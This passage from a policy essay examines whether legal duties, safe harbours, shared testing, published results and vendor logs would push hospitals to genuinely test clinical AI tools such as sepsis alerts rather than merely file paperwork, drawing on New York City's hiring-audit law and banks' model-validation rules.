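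The team reported six assessments of tools that would each affect between several dozen and tens of thousands of patients a year. Only two of the tools had moved on to planning and implementation, which suggests that the review was more than a formality, though the other four had not necessarily been rejected. Six is well below the nine or so uses of AI that the average hospital with any AI reported in 2025.

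*Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Stanford study, measured the staff time needed to audit two models that help doctors decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for end-of-life care. The audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. That is about 58 hours per model, which a large teaching hospital can manage. The delay may be the bigger problem, because a vendor could update its software before the audit finished.

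An independent rural hospital might have 20 beds, 700 admissions a year and five AI tools, all bought from vendors. At Stanford's rate, auditing all five once would take about 290 hours, or seven weeks of one person's full-time work. The hospital might manage to find the hours, but it is less likely to employ anyone who can extract and analyse the data. The person who comes closest may also run the phones, the network and the record system.

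Even with a skilled analyst, the hospital would have too few patients. At the 4% sepsis rate in the earlier worked example, it sees 28 cases a year, so it would need more than two years of records to collect the 62 cases required for even a rough measure of sensitivity. It could not check surgical patients or any other group separately.

The Joint Commission says it designed its certification to work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The guidance likewise tells hospitals to scale their monitoring to their setting and to use the quality and safety structures they already have. This is fair to small hospitals, but if Stanford and a 20-bed hospital can earn the same certificate, it can't mean that both have measured how their alerts perform.

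Small hospitals are also unlikely to avoid the problem by using less AI. After adjusting for size, ownership and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were about eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. The gap for generative AI was only three points, which could be due to chance. These hospitals are catching up on generative AI, but their rate of accuracy testing for predictive AI stayed at 59% from 2023 to 2024.

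## What would make a duty produce evaluation instead of paperwork

A hospital can ignore a voluntary certificate, but it could not ignore a legal duty to vet its AI systems. It could respond by testing them, or by writing policies, holding committee meetings and filing the vendor's brochures in the hope that this would be enough if a patient sued.

### Why liability might lead to testing

If Ruth Hale could make her hospital pay for the loss of her kidneys, the hospital would have a financial reason to find out beforehand that its sepsis alert misses surgical patients. Under the constructive knowledge rule from Johnson's case, it would gain nothing by failing to check. Copying other hospitals would not protect it, because Judge Hand's tugboat case allows a jury to find a whole trade careless. Buying no AI might not be safe, since Mello and Guha expect that courts could eventually see a refusal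 to adopt useful tools as harmful.

The hospital's insurer would also ask questions, because it pays the claims and sees claims from many hospitals. In the 1980s, for example, the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals found that anaesthetists accounted for far more than their share of claim costs. The hospitals then required staff to monitor every anaesthetised patient's breathing and circulation continuously. Serious accidents became rarer afterwards, though there had been too few to rule out chance.

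Finally, a hospital that expects to pay damages over a vendor's exaggerated claims will ask for better data before it buys. If 300 customers ask how often the alert misses sepsis after surgery, the vendor has a good reason to find out.

### Why it might lead to files

A lawyer or surveyor can read a hospital's policies in an afternoon, but needs data, an expert and often several years of cases to judge how well an alert works. After Frigo's case, which depended largely on a podiatrist's missing qualifications, a hospital's lawyer could reasonably conclude that paperwork matters most.

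The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this pattern in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how 346 organisations responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide what compliance looked like. Many created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not managers hired and promoted people differently. Edelman called these symbolic structures, but she did not think they were always empty, since the staff of such an office may push for real change.

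In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues studied about 1,000 federal employment opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly. Both conditions would often apply to an injured patient suing over a model that nobody can interpret.

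Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made a related argument about corporate crime and regulation in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an internal compliance programme. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that many are largely for show. In her account, the liability rules deter too little misconduct and lead companies to spend heavily on programmes that may not work, which benefits the lawyers and compliance consultants who design them.

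The 2025 guidance on AI could easily produce the same result. A hospital can set up everything Palmieri and colleagues expect it to need, from governance structures to monitoring dashboards, without knowing how many sepsis cases its alert misses.

### What a hospital expects to pay

The two arguments disagree mainly about how much of the harm a careless hospital would have to pay for. In an invented example, a paper file on a hospital's alerts costs $20,000 and a proper test costs $200,000. The test costs $180,000 more and prevents $600,000 of harm to patients.

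Spending $180,000 on testing to prevent $600,000 in harm is a good use of money overall. But a hospital guided only by liability compares the cost of testing with the payments it would avoid, so it will test only if it expects to pay for more than 30% of the harm (180,000 / 600,000).

The threshold changes with the rules. Suppose testing can't prevent another $300,000 of harm, because even a good alert misses some cases.

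| Situation | The hospital tests if patients would otherwise recover more than | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 30% of the harm | 180 / 600 |
| A paper file defeats half of the claims that would otherwise succeed | 60% | 180 / (600 × ½) |
| The test report helps patients recover an extra 20% of the unpreventable harm | 40% | (180 + 60) / 600 |
| The law protects hospitals that test from all claims, but not hospitals that only keep files | 20% | 180 / 900 |
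| Shared testing and vendor data cut the extra cost to $60,000 | 10% | 60 / 600 |

In practice, patients recover far less than 30%. The classic estimate comes from *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991), which matched the records of more than 31,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers found 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom eight had filed a claim, or about 1.5% when weighted to represent the state. Statewide, there were only 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim, but reviewers found no negligent injury in most of the sampled patients who filed claims.

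Later estimates are similar. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert et al., 2000) found that 97% of patients with negligent injuries in 1992 did not sue. In a 2006 study of 1,452 closed claims, Studdert and colleagues found that 73% of patients injured by error were paid. Claims have probably become rarer since then, because the number of successful claims per doctor fell by more than half between the early 1990s and 2014.

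If 3% of injured patients sue and 73% of those recover their full losses, the hospital expects to pay for about 2.2% of the harm, or $13,000 of the $600,000. Awards would have to be about 14 times the harm before liability alone justified the test. Insurance doesn't solve this problem, because an insurer that expects to save $13,000 in claims has no reason to offer a $180,000 discount for testing.

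These claim rates may be too low for AI. They include many minor injuries, and people with serious injuries are more likely to sue. One discovery about an alert could also produce many claims at once. If a newspaper reported that the alert had failed on surgical wards for three years, lawyers could look for every patient who had developed sepsis there. But the rates could also be too high, since most patients will never know that an alert should have gone off. Even at five times the estimate, the share would be 11%, which is enough only in the last row of the table.

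A duty enforced only by lawsuits would therefore probably not make testing worth the cost to a hospital. Many hospitals already test without such a duty, presumably because their doctors want tools that work and because missed sepsis leads to long, expensive stays. The law could strengthen those motives by making tests cheaper and paperwork less useful as a legal defence.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

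New York City already requires some users of AI systems to have them tested. Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

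For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

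Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit based on a published ratio could cost much more. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers withheld the bad ones.

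Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. About half included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did publish some unfavourable numbers. The larger problem was the quality of the tests. Some auditors used randomly generated scores, which would give every group a similar ratio whatever the real tool did. Employers could also pool their data, so an audit on one company's website might include few or none of its own applicants. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, although they thought this unlikely.

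A properly calculated overall ratio can also miss disparities at individual steps. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. An audit of the New York kind would have found no significant difference. The paper found five disparities when it examined each step separately, including a ratio of 0.76 for shortlists for full-time jobs. Similarly, a hospital that reports only its alert's overall accuracy can hide how the alert performs for surgical patients.

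The city did little to enforce the law. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who ran the agency responsible, told the city council that her agency lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency received only two complaints in the two years under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

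The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including getting technical help with reviewing audits. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it refused to look into why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential problems. Enforcement may now improve. The agency has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division, and algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

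DLA Piper's advice to employers after the comptroller's audit supports both theories. As Krawiec would predict, it recommends keeping organised compliance records and having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege. But it also warns employers not to assume that a vendor's audit is good enough. The prospect of a competent inspector seems to have made real audits more valuable.

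### How banks validate their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio might lose. From 2011, federal supervisors expected banks to validate those models. In April 2026, three agencies replaced the old guidance with a shorter version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Much of the guidance for banks would suit a hospital. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank has an urgent reason to start sooner, it should limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The bank then compares the model's output with what happened. Reviewers need enough expertise and independence to criticise a model and enough influence to get it changed, which the guidance calls "effective challenge". Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. According to the guidance, the quality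 of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank is organised.

But the guidance is not enforceable, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and agents, on which the agencies plan to request information, according to KPMG (2026). The agencies also withdrew the examiners' handbook on model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). These changes could free banks from box-ticking or let weak banks do less.

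No study appears to measure whether the 2011 guidance reduced losses from bad models. One well-known failure came soon after it. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio, which then lost about $6 billion. The bank's own 2013 report found that the reviewers had required too little testing against past results, and that staff ran the model through spreadsheets, one with an error that made the risk look smaller.

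Banks should have more reason than hospitals to test their models, because a bank bears most of the loss when its model fails, while a hospital's patients bear most of the harm. Examiners can also ask large banks to show their tests. If a bank's review could still fail under those conditions, a duty on hospitals would need much more than an instruction to validate.

### Judging results or documents

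A court or surveyor could judge a hospital by how well its AI systems perform. Patients care about performance, and a hospital can't meet that standard by filling in a template. The main difficulty is small numbers of cases. Suppose a rural hospital sees 28 sepsis cases a year and must show that its alert catches at least 70% of them. By chance, a good alert that catches 80% in the long run would fail in about 9% of years, and a poor one that catches 60% would pass in about 15%. A pass mark also gives hospitals a reason to define sepsis in whatever way makes the alert look best.

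Documents take less work to check than evaluations and are easier to judge consistently. For some duties, such as keeping an inventory of tools, the document is most of what matters. But if a written policy is enough to meet a duty, hospitals will write the policy and skip the evaluation.

A better approach is to judge whether the hospital's test could have detected a serious problem and what the hospital changed in response to the results. A careful hospital would then not be liable just because its alert missed a patient, which avoids the "guarantor" problem Justice Flaherty raised in Thompson's case.

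### A safe harbour for testing

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it meets certain conditions. The law could presume that a hospital was careful if it had tested an alert on its own patients and acted on the results. In the invented example, full protection lowered the threshold for testing from 30% to 20%. This protection would also reassure hospitals that worry a test report will become a plaintiff's strongest evidence. New York City's employers had no such protection when they published their audits.

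Krawiec's criticism applies to this idea. Once the law lists the conditions, consultants will sell hospitals the cheapest way to satisfy them. If a paper file qualifies, the hospital gains nothing by testing. A patient like Hale would also lose her claim even if the test was mediocre.

The protection should therefore be a presumption that patients can rebut, and it should depend on things that are hard to fake. A hospital should lose the protection if it knew about a failure and kept the alert running unchanged, as Hale's hospital did after the two incident reports.

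### Whether peer review privilege should cover AI tests

Hospitals will argue that staff won't record bad results if a patient's lawyer can read them. They have a point, since a hospital's lawyers may advise against any test whose results a court could order the hospital to hand over. But doctors have less reason to hold back criticism of a sepsis alert than of a colleague they have to keep working with. Keeping the test results from patients' lawyers would also hide the best evidence of what the hospital knew.

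Existing law suggests a compromise. HortySpringer (2026) advises hospitals to review credentialing files document by document, because state law may protect a committee's minutes and evaluations but not the underlying source documents. For AI, the committee's discussion could stay confidential, while patients who sue would be able to see the counts of cases, misses and false alarms. Hospitals could still share what they learn about a tool's failures, because federal law lets them send safety information in confidence to patient safety organisations.

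Opening the figures without a safe harbour would make testing less attractive, as the 40% row in the table shows. A legislature that wants hospitals to test should probably adopt both together.

### Shared testing for small hospitals

Shared testing would lower costs the most. If ten hospitals split $120,000 of common work and each spends $60,000 on its own local checks, each pays $72,000, and the threshold falls to 12%. Pooling also gives them enough cases to measure rare failures. Palmieri and colleagues expect differences in safety between hospitals to widen without shared testing.

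The objection to shared tests is that a hospital may rely on one that includes none of its patients. A similar problem arose in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues found that several large employers' reports had results that appeared to come from the same analysis. A shared test should therefore show each hospital's results separately, even if the hospital has few cases, and each hospital should run its own silent trial to check its data feeds.

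### A duty to publish results

If hospitals had to publish their tests, buyers could compare products before signing a contract, and a vendor whose alert failed at six hospitals could not easily sell it to a seventh. Such a duty can go wrong, as it did in New York, where employers decided whether they were covered, published their audits on scattered web pages, and sometimes replaced last year's audit with this year's at the same address.

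Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection that keeps old audits and identifies each tool's version. Hospitals should also have to list every clinical AI tool they use, so that readers can see which ones haven't been tested. Without that list, a hospital that hasn't tested its AI looks the same as one that has no AI.

Published figures can be misleading, because an alert will look worse at a hospital with more complicated patients. Hospitals might also leave difficult patient groups out of their tests, much as some surgeons may avoid difficult cases when colleagues are counting complications. Requiring every report to cover the same patient groups would reduce both problems but not remove them.

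### Vendors' logs

Hospitals need a vendor's logs to monitor an alert, and patients like Hale need them to prove it failed. Mello and Guha suggest that policymakers require developers to disclose more. A specific rule could require vendors to keep these logs for several years and give them to the hospital on request and to a patient's lawyer under a court order.

Vendors will object that logs reveal trade secrets and contain patients' data, but a log of inputs, scores and version numbers does not reveal the code, and the hospital already holds most of the patient data. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since hourly scores for 170 patients come to about 1.5 million entries a year, or 1.5 gigabytes at one kilobyte each. Logs for an agent or a chat assistant would be larger and harder to search. If nobody reads the logs, the duty could become another filing exercise, so it would be most useful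 alongside a duty to test.

### Signs of a real evaluation

A surveyor, insurer or patient's lawyer who has only an hour with a hospital's records could look for these signs:

- The hospital wrote down what would count as failure before it ran the test.
- The test could have failed. A report based on invented patients or random scores could not have.
- The report gives the number of cases the tool missed, with separate figures for the groups most at risk.
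- Whoever decided which patients were really ill did not work for the vendor and had not seen the tool's output.
- The version in the report is the version now running.
- The hospital has refused a tool, narrowed its use or switched it off because of a test.
- A nurse on the night shift knows how to stop the tool and what to do without it.
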